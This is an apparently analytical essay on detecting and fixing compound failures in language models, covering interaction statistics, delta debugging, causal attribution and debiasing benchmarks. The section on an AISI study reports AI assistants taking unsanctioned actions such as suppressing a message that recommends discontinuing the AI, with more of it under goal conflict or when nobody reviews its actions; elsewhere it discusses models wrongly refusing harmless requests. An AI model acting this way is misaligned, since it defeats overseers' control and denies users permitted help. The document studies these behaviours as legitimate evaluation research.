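Ten biases form 45 pairs. If none of them interact and the tests are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one pair will be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, this raises the requirement in the example from 1,230 to about 2,650 trials per condition. Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* applies either method to all the comparisons it makes, so users can't correct only for the ones they chose to report. Researchers can instead name a few pairs in advance and test only those.

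A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that the effects are additive. If the joint error rate in the example were exactly 5%, 1,230 trials per condition would give a confidence interval for the interaction of about ±1.9 points around zero, which is nearly as large as each single effect. Narrowing it to ±1 point would require about 4,440 trials per condition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits fixed in advance for claims of no difference. It also runs the whole analysis on two samples from the same model, where any difference detected must be a false positive. The equivalent check for interactions is a factorial experiment with two placebo cues.

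Error rates near 0% or 100% also make interactions hard to measure. If adding the effects predicts more than 100%, the joint effect cannot be superadditive in probability, so testers should use a pilot experiment to find questions of moderate difficulty. They should then measure the interaction on other questions of the same kind, since some of the pilot questions will have looked moderate by chance. Even 0 errors in 800 trials is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.4%. Log-odds are infinite at 0%, so ordinary logistic regression may fail to give a usable estimate.

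Automated graders, usually other language models, also make mistakes. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct answers in every condition. The measured contrast is then 88% of the true one (90% minus 2%), and the false alarms add noise. Together, these effects raise the required sample size from 1,230 to about 2,240 trials per condition. The grading errors also change the interaction in log-odds from −0.09 to +0.22, so a grader can reverse the interaction's sign even when its error rates are the same in every condition.

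A grader that reacts to the cues is worse, because it can make an interaction appear where none exists. Suppose the true error rates are 1% with neither cue, 3% with either cue alone and 5% with both, so the effects of the cues simply add. If the grader is perfect except that it flags 3% of correct answers when both cues are present, the measured interaction is almost 3 points. Testers can hide the cues from the grader where the task allows it. They should also have people check a random sample of answers from every condition, including answers the grader marked correct.

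### Twelve factors at once

The AISI study by Järviniemi and colleagues compared 23 models in log-odds, using 628,653 samples from 11 simulated workplaces. In one of these, an AI assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers used language models to judge whether the AI had taken an unsanctioned action of this kind.

Six of the 12 factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an AI pursuing goals of its own. They included whether the AI had an assigned goal, whether its goals conflicted with those of the people around it, and whether someone would review its actions. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. The levels of all 12 factors form about 7.4 million combinations, so the researchers set each factor independently at random in every run. Goal conflicts were therefore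 about equally common with and without human review, which kept the effect of one from being mistaken for the effect of the other. Every run also provided information about all 12 factors.

They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression,

$$\text{log-odds} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $F_i$ is the level of factor $i$ and $c_i(F_i)$ its effect. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated range of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with the data. This helps when a model almost never misbehaves. GPT-5, for example, took no unsanctioned action in ten of the 11 environments, and the prior keeps its estimates there from running off to infinity.

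Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and the strategic share was between 30% and 70% in most models. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that an assigned goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of the behaviour by roughly 1.5. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour also had large effects, as did instructions to act independently or consult people. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything made little difference.

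The overall role of strategic factors did not change with capability. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from a scenario about buying computer chips, where a model that asked the user for clarification could count as misbehaving. When the researchers left out that scenario and three other ambiguous ones, the effect shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

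The number of samples makes the pooled results look more certain than they are. The 11 environments come from only six basic scenarios, and the pooled equation assumes that a factor has the same effect in all of them. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a better analysis would count a large sample from one environment as a single observation of a model's general sensitivity. Reusing scenarios causes the same problem as repeating questions.

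### What the data could show about interactions

The equation has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each factor's effect in log-odds does not depend on the other factors. Rates of misbehaviour can still be superadditive, as in any formula that adds effects in log-odds.

According to an appendix, the researchers made one exploratory check for interactions, testing whether an action's chance of success mattered more when the AI had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or when it had particular instructions about how to reason. They found nothing significant and didn't look further, because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and harder to estimate, and thought that many would average out across models and environments. The first two reasons are sound as general expectations, but if interactions average out across models, that is a reason to analyse models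 separately. The check also covered only a few of the 66 possible pairs of factors.

Another appendix describes how the researchers ran selected settings 30 times each, for a few combinations of model and environment, to estimate how well any formula could predict behaviour from the settings. On average, a regression with extra factors specific to each environment explained only about half of the variation estimated to be predictable, and the 12-factor equation often explained much less. Interactions might account for part of the rest, as might unrecorded differences between runs, such as which transcripts the AI had to review in one environment.

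The code and transcripts are public, so anyone could add the missing interaction terms. The interaction between the assigned goal and the goal conflict is an obvious first choice, since a conflict should affect an AI more if it has a goal. However, the researchers deliberately oversampled settings they expected to cause trouble. An assigned goal was present in 89% of runs and a conflict in 75%, which leaves only 2.75% of runs with neither. If the four conditions have similar variances, estimating this interaction takes 3.4 times as many runs as with equal groups. Across the nine environments that varied both factors, about 14,000 runs should have neither, which is enough for a useful pooled estimate. A single model in a single environment may have fewer than a hundred such runs.

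### Circular analysis

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their scenarios, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised the scenarios until it appeared. They warn that this can lead to *circular analysis*, in which the way researchers find a failure distorts their conclusions about its causes.

Suppose that threatening to replace an AI has no effect on it, but that 5% of scenario texts trigger misbehaviour through some accident of their exact wording. A tester keeps writing versions that include the threat until one triggers misbehaviour. Deleting the threat then produces a new text, which has only a 5% chance of triggering misbehaviour, so the problem usually disappears and the threat appears to have caused it. Deleting the date or an irrelevant email would usually stop the misbehaviour too, so every ingredient looks necessary and the tester seems to have discovered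 a large compound failure. In practice, an edited text keeps some of the original's accidents of wording, so misbehaviour falls by less, but the bias is in the same direction.

Running the tuned scenario again does not solve this, because new answers correct for luck in the model's sampling but not for luck in the wording.

The researchers' main safeguard was to test each revision on randomly chosen factor settings and models. They kept a revision only if it raised misbehaviour on average, so the final scenarios were less closely fitted to any one combination. This protection was incomplete because the settings were sampled unevenly. A goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, so the tuning had more opportunity to find wordings that work with a conflict than without one, which could exaggerate the effect of conflict. The researchers mention this bias but do not consider it a major limitation.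 Using each level of a factor equally often during tuning would avoid most of it.

A stronger safeguard is to tune on some scenarios and measure the effects on others. The held-out scenarios need their own wording and details, since light paraphrases may retain chance features that affected the tuning results. Some held-out scenarios will probably produce no failures, but testers should keep them in the results because dropping them would reintroduce selection bias.

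*Preregistration*, publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data, helps prevent researchers from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. For an interaction, the plan should name the pairs of factors, the outcome, the scale, the wordings and the number of trials. Järviniemi and colleagues preregistered their three research questions and listed their departures from the plan, such as leaving out three expensive models, but their check for interactions was exploratory. Someone reanalysing the public data could search half of the transcripts for interactions and test any they found on the other half, which would guard against chance findings. But both halves come from the same tuned environments, so only new scenarios could show whether an interaction exists outside them.

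## Tracing a failure back to its joint causes

After a real failure, testers have a wrong answer and must work out which parts of the prompt or which recent system changes produced it. The obvious method, removing suspected causes one at a time, can miss joint causes completely.

### Reproducing the failure

The investigator first reruns the failing request with the same model version, sampling settings, system prompt, user profile, search results, tool outputs and earlier messages. Retyping only the user's question may leave out one of the causes.

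Even an exact repeat of a test can give a different result. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) advises researchers to assume that all tests behave this way, and distinguishes two reasons. The outcome may be random, with the same chances in every run, or something that affects it may change between runs. For example, an agent might save notes in its first run and read them in its second. Repetition averages out randomness but doesn't remove the effect of leftover notes, so testers should restore the same starting state before every run.

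Testers also need enough runs to tell failure rates apart. In the earlier example, the error rate is 1% with neither of two biases, 3% with only one and 8% with both. Telling 8% from 3% with 80% power takes about 320 answers per condition. If a prompt fails 60% of the time and removing one cue lowers this to 20%, about 20 answers per condition are enough, so it helps to find a prompt that fails often. Testers should then confirm the cause on other questions, because accidents of wording may partly explain why that prompt fails so often.

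### Removing parts and adding them back

Testers can remove parts from the failing prompt or add parts to a clean one that doesn't fail, and the two methods can give very different results. In all four invented cases below, two biases together raise the error rate from 1% to 8%.

| How the biases combine | Error rate with either one alone | Adding one to the clean prompt | Removing one from the failing prompt |
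|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 4.5% | +3.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Stronger together | 3% | +2 points | −5 points |
| Harmful only together | 1% | no change | −7 points |
| Either one is enough | 8% | +7 points | no change |

Removing parts one at a time fails in the last case, because each bias looks harmless while the other still causes the error. Adding parts one at a time fails when the biases are harmful only together. Testers should therefore try both adding and removing parts, and also remove suspected biases in groups. Removing both biases at once brings the error rate down to 1% in every row.

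### Delta debugging

Trying every group by hand takes too long when there are many suspected causes. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced *delta debugging*, an automatic search for programs that fail after a set of changes. It splits the changes into two halves and tests each half alone. If one half fails, the search continues inside it. If both halves pass, the failure requires changes from both, which Zeller calls interference. The search then looks through each half in turn, with all of the other half applied.

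In Zeller's example there are eight changes, and the program fails only if changes 3 and 6 are both present.

| Test | Changes included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fail |
| 5 | 3 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fail, so 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6 | Fail |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Pass, so 6 is needed |

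The search takes seven tests, while trying the pairs one by one could take 28. Even if all the changes are necessary, the search takes fewer than two tests per change.

Zeller also tried the method on a new release of the debugger GDB that no longer worked with a graphical interface. The release had 178,000 changed lines, and the search took 470 tests and 48 hours to isolate the one responsible. That line made GDB print "Argument list" instead of "Arguments", which the interface could not interpret. Keeping related changes together cut the search to 289 tests and 20 hours. Testers could similarly keep each retrieved document or earlier message in a prompt whole at first, and split it only if it contributes to the failure.

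The basic search relies on three assumptions that language models can violate:

- Adding parts to a failing configuration never makes it pass. A correct reminder in a prompt can do exactly that.
- Only one set of parts causes the failure. If two separate sets are each enough, the search finds one, and Zeller recommends removing it and searching again.
- Every combination gives a clear result. Removing half of an instruction may leave nonsense. Zeller's extended version treats such results as unresolved and tries smaller pieces.

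Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt later adapted the method to shorten failing inputs. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the preprint of their 2002 paper, describes a Mozilla browser crash that the software reduced from 95 user actions to three. The software stops when removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear, but removing two parts at once might still leave a shorter input that fails.

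Suppose an input contains, in order, a misleading detail, an instruction to ignore the next sentence, a correct reminder, and a second misleading detail. The two misleading details are jointly enough to cause an error. If only the instruction is removed, the model heeds the reminder and avoids the error. If only the reminder is removed, the instruction makes the model ignore the second misleading detail, which also prevents the error. The search therefore keeps all four parts, although the two misleading details would be enough.

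A shortened prompt must also fail in the same way as the original. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used delta debugging to find the words that make models refuse harmless requests. In a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, the search isolated the word "kill". The model answered when "kill" was replaced with "terminate". Across two benchmarks, rewriting such triggers reduced wrongful refusals by 69% on average.

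In another of their examples, a user asks for help with a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the search reduces the request to "create misleading". This removes the context that made the request harmless, so refusing the fragment is no longer clearly a mistake. Similarly, if a tester of the hospital assistant deletes the scan that contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, endorsing the diagnosis may no longer be an error.

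### When the same prompt sometimes passes

Random outputs can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose changes 3 and 6 together cause a failure only 80% of the time. Three of the seven tests above have to fail for the search to find the right pair. With one run per test, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 51%, so the search would go wrong about half the time.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) addresses this problem in simulations of elevators and a small robot vehicle. Its basic method runs each shortened test 30 times and keeps it only if it fails about as often as the original and in a similar way. A faster method accepts a shortened test if the first run reproduces the failure, and otherwise does the 30 runs. In the elevator simulations, the shortened tests reproduced the original failures more reliably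 than the full tests did, perhaps because removing irrelevant events also removed some of the randomness.

Thirty runs are too few for rare failures, however, since telling an error rate of 8% from one of 3% takes hundreds.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used delta debugging to shorten the worked examples in prompts that asked six models to translate programming requests into logical formulas. The search deleted as much of the examples as it could without changing the output. It repeated every successful test once and treated the result as unresolved if the outputs differed. On average, 65% of the examples' text was unnecessary, ranging from 38% to 87% across models and settings. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure was 64% without random sampling and 73% with it. A minimal prompt is therefore specific to one model and its settings, and other minimal prompts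 may exist for the same model and settings.

For a gradual error, the result also depends on what counts as a failure. In the threshold model, error rates are 2.3% with one bias, 15.9% with two and 50% with three. If testers count a prompt as failing when its error rate exceeds 10%, any two biases are enough to cause a failure, but if they set the limit at 40%, all three are necessary. Testers should choose the limit before the search and report it with the result.

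### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed the change on 7 April.
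- On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. It removed the line on 20 April.

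| Period | Lower effort | Reasoning bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | No | No | Yes |

Only the first two of these three changes overlapped, although the headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls all three "overlapping". The length limit arrived six days after the bug fix, so it cannot have combined with either of the other two. The changes affected different users at different times, which made separate faults look like one broad, inconsistent decline.

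The lower effort setting and the bug could have made each other worse during the 12 days when both were active. A rough test would be to compare sessions that users resumed after an hour's break across four periods: before 4 March, when neither fault was active, then with lower effort alone, with both faults, and with the bug alone. Anthropic published no such comparison.

Claude Code session logs could be used to compare sessions affected by the effort setting, the bug, both or neither. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Sorting such files by date and idle time would give the four groups. The evidence would still be weaker than an experiment, because users could change the effort setting themselves and the bug was active alone for only three days.

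Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, which had passed code reviews and automated tests. The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Because this display change hid the harm from the faulty change, an engineer who removed it would have seen more failures and might have blamed the removal. Reading the code could also reveal the bug. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty change and the relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

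Anthropic describes only one of the three changes, the length limit, as a joint cause, saying the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

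Removing a line from the full prompt measures its effect when all the other lines are present, but doesn't show whether it would have been harmless without the other changes. Testing that would take a factorial experiment on the length limit and the other changes, and Anthropic has published none. The earlier tests found no problem, but they used fewer evaluations and could have missed a line that was harmful by itself. An interaction is plausible, and Anthropic's engineers may have unpublished evidence, but it is as unproven as the one in the GPT-4o update.

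### Dividing the blame

After an incident, people often want to know what share of the failure each cause is responsible for. If the error rate is 1% with neither bias, 3% with either one alone and 8% with both, the two biases together add 7 points, and removing either one saves 5. By this measure, each bias is responsible for 71% of the harm, or 143% in total. As in the hospital fault tree, the shares overlap, in this case because both savings include the 3-point interaction. Adding each bias separately to a clean prompt leaves out the interaction, and the two 2-point increases account for only 57% of the harm.

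The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, gives shares that do add up. It is the average increase that a bias causes, taken over every order in which a tester could add the biases. In the example, a bias adds 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. For bias A, the formula is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{10}-p_{00})+(p_{11}-p_{01})\right].$$

With two biases, the Shapley value gives each bias its single effect plus half of the interaction, which equals its main effect. With three, the two measures can differ. In the threshold model, the Shapley values are 16.6 points each and add up to the full increase of 49.9, while the main effects are 15.9 points each and add up to 47.6.

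A Shapley value does not predict how much a fix will help. Each bias has a value of 3.5 points in all four cases in the earlier table, yet removing one bias reduces errors by 3.5, 5, 7 or 0 points, depending on the case. An equal split also does not mean that each bias caused half of the errors by itself.

The split also depends on how the tester lists the causes. If two biases are harmful only together, each gets 3.5 of the 7 points. Suppose the tester then divides one of them, an expert's opinion, into the opinion and its confident tone, and both turn out to be necessary. Each of the three parts now gets 2.3 points, so the expert's total share rises from 3.5 to 4.7 although the model behaves the same way. Shapley values are useful for summarising many factors, but a developer choosing a fix should look at the error rates with and without each one.

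### Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

Regression can estimate the effects of many parts of a prompt at once. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, for the answer to 3+2. Before the question, they put one of seven instructions, or none, and any subset of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, which made 8,192 prompts. The outcome was the probability of the answer "5" divided by its probability when the model saw only the question.

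Adding up the effects of the individual parts explained 72% of the variation in Mistral's scores and 76% in GPT-OSS's. The estimated effects were almost perfectly correlated with the Shapley values (0.97 and 0.997), as expected, because the coefficients in such a balanced experiment are main effects. Some effects would have been hard to guess. For example, telling GPT-OSS to pretend to be a maths expert lowered its score about as much as telling it to ignore what came next.

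When Lauziere and colleagues added interaction terms, most of the terms for pairs of wrong examples were positive (11 of the 14 they kept for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), so a second wrong example tended to do less harm than it would have alone. This may be partly because the score cannot fall below zero, which leaves less room for each additional wrong example to lower it. The experiment used only one very easy question, so the individual coefficients may not apply to other tasks.

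Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, analysed single answers in more detail. Their method masks different combinations of words and measures the log-odds of the correct answer each time. It then gives every set of words $S$ a joint effect,

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S'),$$

where $v(S')$ is the log-odds when only the words in $S'$ are visible. For two words, this is the familiar interaction contrast in log-odds. For example, "green" and "hand" together can suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone.

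The researchers tested 50 open models on prompts that differed only in minor formatting, such as "Answers" versus "ANSWERS". In the cases they examined closely, 60% to 80% of the important joint effects changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same, so an explanation of a failure under one format may not hold under another. Effects that involved many words were the least stable. This may be partly due to measurement, since the joint effect of five words combines 32 separate outputs and small changes in each can add up.

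The joint effects always add up to the model's exact output, but this follows from the algebra and would be true of any function, so it doesn't prove that the model uses these word combinations internally. The number of masked prompts doubles with each added word, so researchers often merge words into phrases or leave less informative words unmasked.

### Which faults caused this failure?

A regression describes average effects over many prompts, but an investigator may want to know which faults caused a particular failure. The simplest test is to ask whether the failure would have happened without a given fault. If two faults were each enough to cause the failure, this test identifies neither as a cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of an *actual cause* that deal with such cases.

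*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies three versions of this definition to fault trees. Its example is a canal lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. The public can watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell, and the operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays shut if the power fails, or if both the public and the operator miss the fish. If all three faults occur, correcting only one of them would not open the lock.

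Under the original and updated definitions, a fault can still be a cause if it would have made a difference in suitably changed circumstances. For example, with the power working, the lock would have opened if the public had noticed the fish. Every member of a minimal cut set that occurred is therefore a cause, so all three faults are causes here.

Under the modified definition, a cause is a smallest set of faults whose removal would have prevented the failure while the other faults stayed as they were. There are two such sets: the power failure with the public's mistake, and the power failure with the operator's mistake. (The paper's own example names the public and the operator instead, but correcting only their mistakes would have left the lock without power.)

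The modified definition suits bias testing best because it depends only on which combinations fail, which testers can measure. Under the other two definitions, the causes can also depend on how the analyst drew the intermediate steps of the tree. Checking a proposed cause is also computationally easier under the modified definition.

"Joint cause" has an unexpected meaning here. If two biases are both necessary for a failure and nothing else is wrong, each counts as a cause by itself, because removing either one prevents the failure. Faults form a joint cause only when they can substitute for each other, so that removing just one doesn't prevent the failure.

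The invented hospital assistant shows both patterns. It endorses a wrong diagnosis if the doctor suggests it and either a misleading detail or an outdated guideline supports it. Suppose one request contains all three. Removing the doctor's opinion prevents the error, so the opinion is a cause by itself. Removing only the detail or only the guideline doesn't prevent the error, so these two are a cause only as a pair. A team that removed one part at a time would identify only the doctor's opinion as a cause. But if that opinion has to stay in the prompt, both the detail and the guideline need correcting to prevent the error.

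These definitions assume that the same faults always produce the same result, and Caltais and colleagues leave probabilities to later work. If the assistant makes the error only 40% of the time when the faults are present, a correct answer after removing the opinion could be luck. Repeated runs can show how much removing the opinion lowers the error rate, but usually not whether it would have prevented that particular wrong answer.

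## Fixing a compound failure and checking the fix

Once testers know which biases cause a failure together, developers can remove one of those biases, make the model harder to mislead in general, or add a check that catches wrong answers before they reach the user. The next table roughly compares these fixes using the threshold model, in which each bias uses up 1 standard deviation of a safety margin of 3 standard deviations. A and B are the biases behind a known failure, and C is a bias that nobody has listed. The last column assumes a check that catches 90% of wrong answers, whatever caused them.

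| Biases present | No fix | A removed | Margin wider by 1 | Check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| A and B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| B and C | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| A, B and C | 50.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 5.0% |

For the known failure, removing A works exactly as well as widening the margin, so a team that retested only that combination could not tell the two fixes apart. When B occurs with C, removing A does nothing, but widening the margin still cuts the error rate from 15.9% to 2.3%.

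Removing a contributor is the obvious choice when it has no legitimate use, such as a program that attaches the wrong patient's scan. But many biases come with useful information. Suppose doctors' opinions are right nine times out of ten, and a diagnostic assistant errs in 2% of cases when it is given a right opinion, 16% when it is given a wrong one and 5% when it is given none. Its overall error rate is 3.4%, and deleting every opinion would raise it to 5%. Removal also fails if another bias can take the place of the missing one.

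Developers can try to widen the margin with a stronger model, more reasoning before the answer, or an instruction to look for misleading cues. They can't know in advance how much margin each change will add, or whether it will help equally against every bias. In the radiology study, such an instruction recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

The drawback of a check is false alarms. If the check in the table also flags 2% of correct answers, on prompts without any bias it raises about 16 false alarms for every real error it catches. Most prompts may have no bias, and users who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the check.

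### Five biases that favour the same answer

A benchmark with several biases in every item gives some evidence on how well general remedies work. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, published in July 2026, uses a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one item, the first sentence describes how Alex, a constable, patrols the city, and the second reads "He probably patrols the entire city" with a few more words. The right answer is "neutral", because Alex could be a woman.

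Five features of this item push models towards "entailment", the answer that the first sentence implies the second. The second sentence is shorter, shares most of its words with the first, resembles it in meaning, contains a speculative word ("probably"), and uses "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. The researchers built 6,000 items with all five features and 6,000 with a random three of the five. They tested four models with and without written reasoning ("thinking").

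| Model | Three biases, no thinking | Three biases, thinking | Five biases, no thinking | Five biases, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

(Another table in the paper puts Qwen3's score with three biases and no thinking at 68.6%, which would make its gain from thinking much smaller.)

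Thinking raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17 points when three biases were present but by only 1.3 points when there were five. If thinking had widened its margin by the same amount in both cases, the threshold model would predict about 78% accuracy with five biases, compared with the observed 57.1%. A remedy that works well against a few biases can therefore do almost nothing against the full combination.

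The scores with five biases may partly reflect a dispute about the right answers, though. Many readers would take "he" to mean the person just named, whatever that person's gender. A model that did so would answer "entailment" on every neutral item and score at most 66.7%. More thinking might not change its reading. This can't be the whole explanation, because error rates were also high on the contradiction items, where the first sentence itself contains "he".

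The artificial construction also limits the results in other ways. The researchers filled four pairs of templates from short lists of names, occupations, speculative words and verb phrases, so the items are much more alike than real text. In the five-bias set, the template also reveals whether the answer is neutral, which a model could learn to exploit. The benchmark has no items that use the same templates with only one bias or no bias. The researchers compare their items with an older dataset that controls one bias, but its sentences are different. The results therefore show that models do badly on items with five biases, but not whether the combined effect equals or exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

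The researchers also tested biases that favour different answers, using sentences from an existing dataset. Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3% on items with similar meanings (which favours "entailment") and few shared words (which favours "neutral"), 73.6% on items with only the first feature, and 71.5% on items with only the second. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that opposite biases partly cancel out. However, only the gap between items with both features and items with only the second is clearly larger than chance, and there is no score for items with neither. If opposite biases do cancel out, removing one could lower accuracy by exposing the other.

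Four existing debiasing methods helped only a little. With five biases and no worked examples in the prompt, the best of them raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.8% in Qwen3-235B, from 46.7% to 52.2% in Gemma 3 27B, and from 34.2% to 41.9% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Subtracting several biases at once

*Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, proposed a method designed for several biases. The method first estimates each bias separately, using a few items that contain only that bias and in which each of the three answers is correct equally often. It averages the probabilities the model gives to each answer across these items. An unbiased model should average one third for each. For example, ChatGPT-4o chose "entailment" for 43.7% of items in which the second sentence was much shorter, about 10 percentage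 points more than an unbiased model would.

They then assume that the effect of a set of biases $S$ is a weighted sum of the separate effects,

$$E_S=\sum_{b\in S}\lambda_b\,(\bar P_b-P_U),$$

where $\bar P_b$ contains the model's average probabilities for items with bias $b$, $P_U$ is one third for each answer, and $\lambda_b$ is the weight of that type of bias. They estimate the weights from 90 items that each contain at least two biases. For a new item, a program detects which biases are present, and the method subtracts $E_S$ from the model's probabilities before choosing an answer.

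The next table shows accuracy on their five-bias items, without worked examples. The method had information about at most four of the five biases, because it never had any about the occupation bias.

| Model | No remedy | Best existing method | New method, three biases known | New method, four biases known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 49.1% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.0% | 48.4% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
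| Gemma 3 27B | 40.8% | 47.8% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 54.8% |

Accuracy on an ordinary dataset changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the correction did no obvious harm there. The correction beat the best existing method by between 1.1 points (ChatGPT-4o) and 14.5 points (Qwen3 8B). Accounting for a fourth bias helped in every model, which suggests that the corrections build on one another.

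The method's weak point is the weighted sum, which avoids measuring every combination of biases but keeps each bias's weight fixed regardless of which others are present. It also adds the effects as probabilities. If they actually add in log-odds, weights that fit two biases will not fit five, and natural datasets rarely contain items with more than two. The method also needs the model's probabilities, a fixed list of answers, and a program that can recognise each bias. Sentence length is feasible for a program to detect, but a doctor's misleading emphasis is harder. The 2026 version of the work keeps the benchmark but omits this method.

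### Fixes that move the problem

A fix can also make a model rely more on a different bias. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this for image recognition in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They trained models to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matched the type of car (an alley for a city car, for example). An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched in 95% of them, so a model could use either the background or the object as a shortcut.

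The researchers then tried a training method that gives extra weight to the groups of pictures on which the model does worst. They gave it labels marking which pictures had an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. The table shows the model's accuracy on pictures like those in training and how many points it falls when the background, the object, or both point to the wrong answer.

| Training corrected for | Ordinary accuracy | Loss, wrong background | Loss, wrong object | Loss, both wrong |
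|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The uncorrected model has a severe compound failure. It loses 69.2 points when both cues are wrong, far more than the 26.5 expected from adding the separate losses. The two effects are nearly additive in log-odds, where adding them predicts an error rate of about 81% with both cues wrong, compared with the actual rate of 71.6%.

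Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the loss from a wrong object, probably because the object still predicts the answer in 95% of the training pictures, so a model that no longer benefits from using the background benefits more from using the object. A team that retested only the original combination would have missed this, because the loss with both cues wrong fell from 69.2 to 56.5 points. Correcting for both worked much better on the combination but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points.

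Li and colleagues also developed a method that trains a separate output layer for each shortcut. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an ordinary accuracy of 96.7%. Developers have to know the types of shortcut in advance to use it.

Their evidence from real photographs is weaker. Models often mistake pictures with a watermark for cardboard boxes, since many training photos of boxes have one. When the researchers trained a model to rely less on texture, a watermark on photos of boxes improved its accuracy by 36 points, up from 30. The test used only 50 photos of boxes, so the six-point rise amounts to three photos.

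*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, left the question of how coexisting shortcuts affect one another to future work. Experiments have since begun to answer it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one social bias, such as bias about religion, can reduce or worsen others.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows a shift during the kind of training that went wrong in the GPT-4o update. The reward models that score answers in this training often prefer long answers, and a common remedy is to subtract a penalty for length. The researchers trained a small Llama model with no penalty, a medium penalty and a large penalty, four times each.

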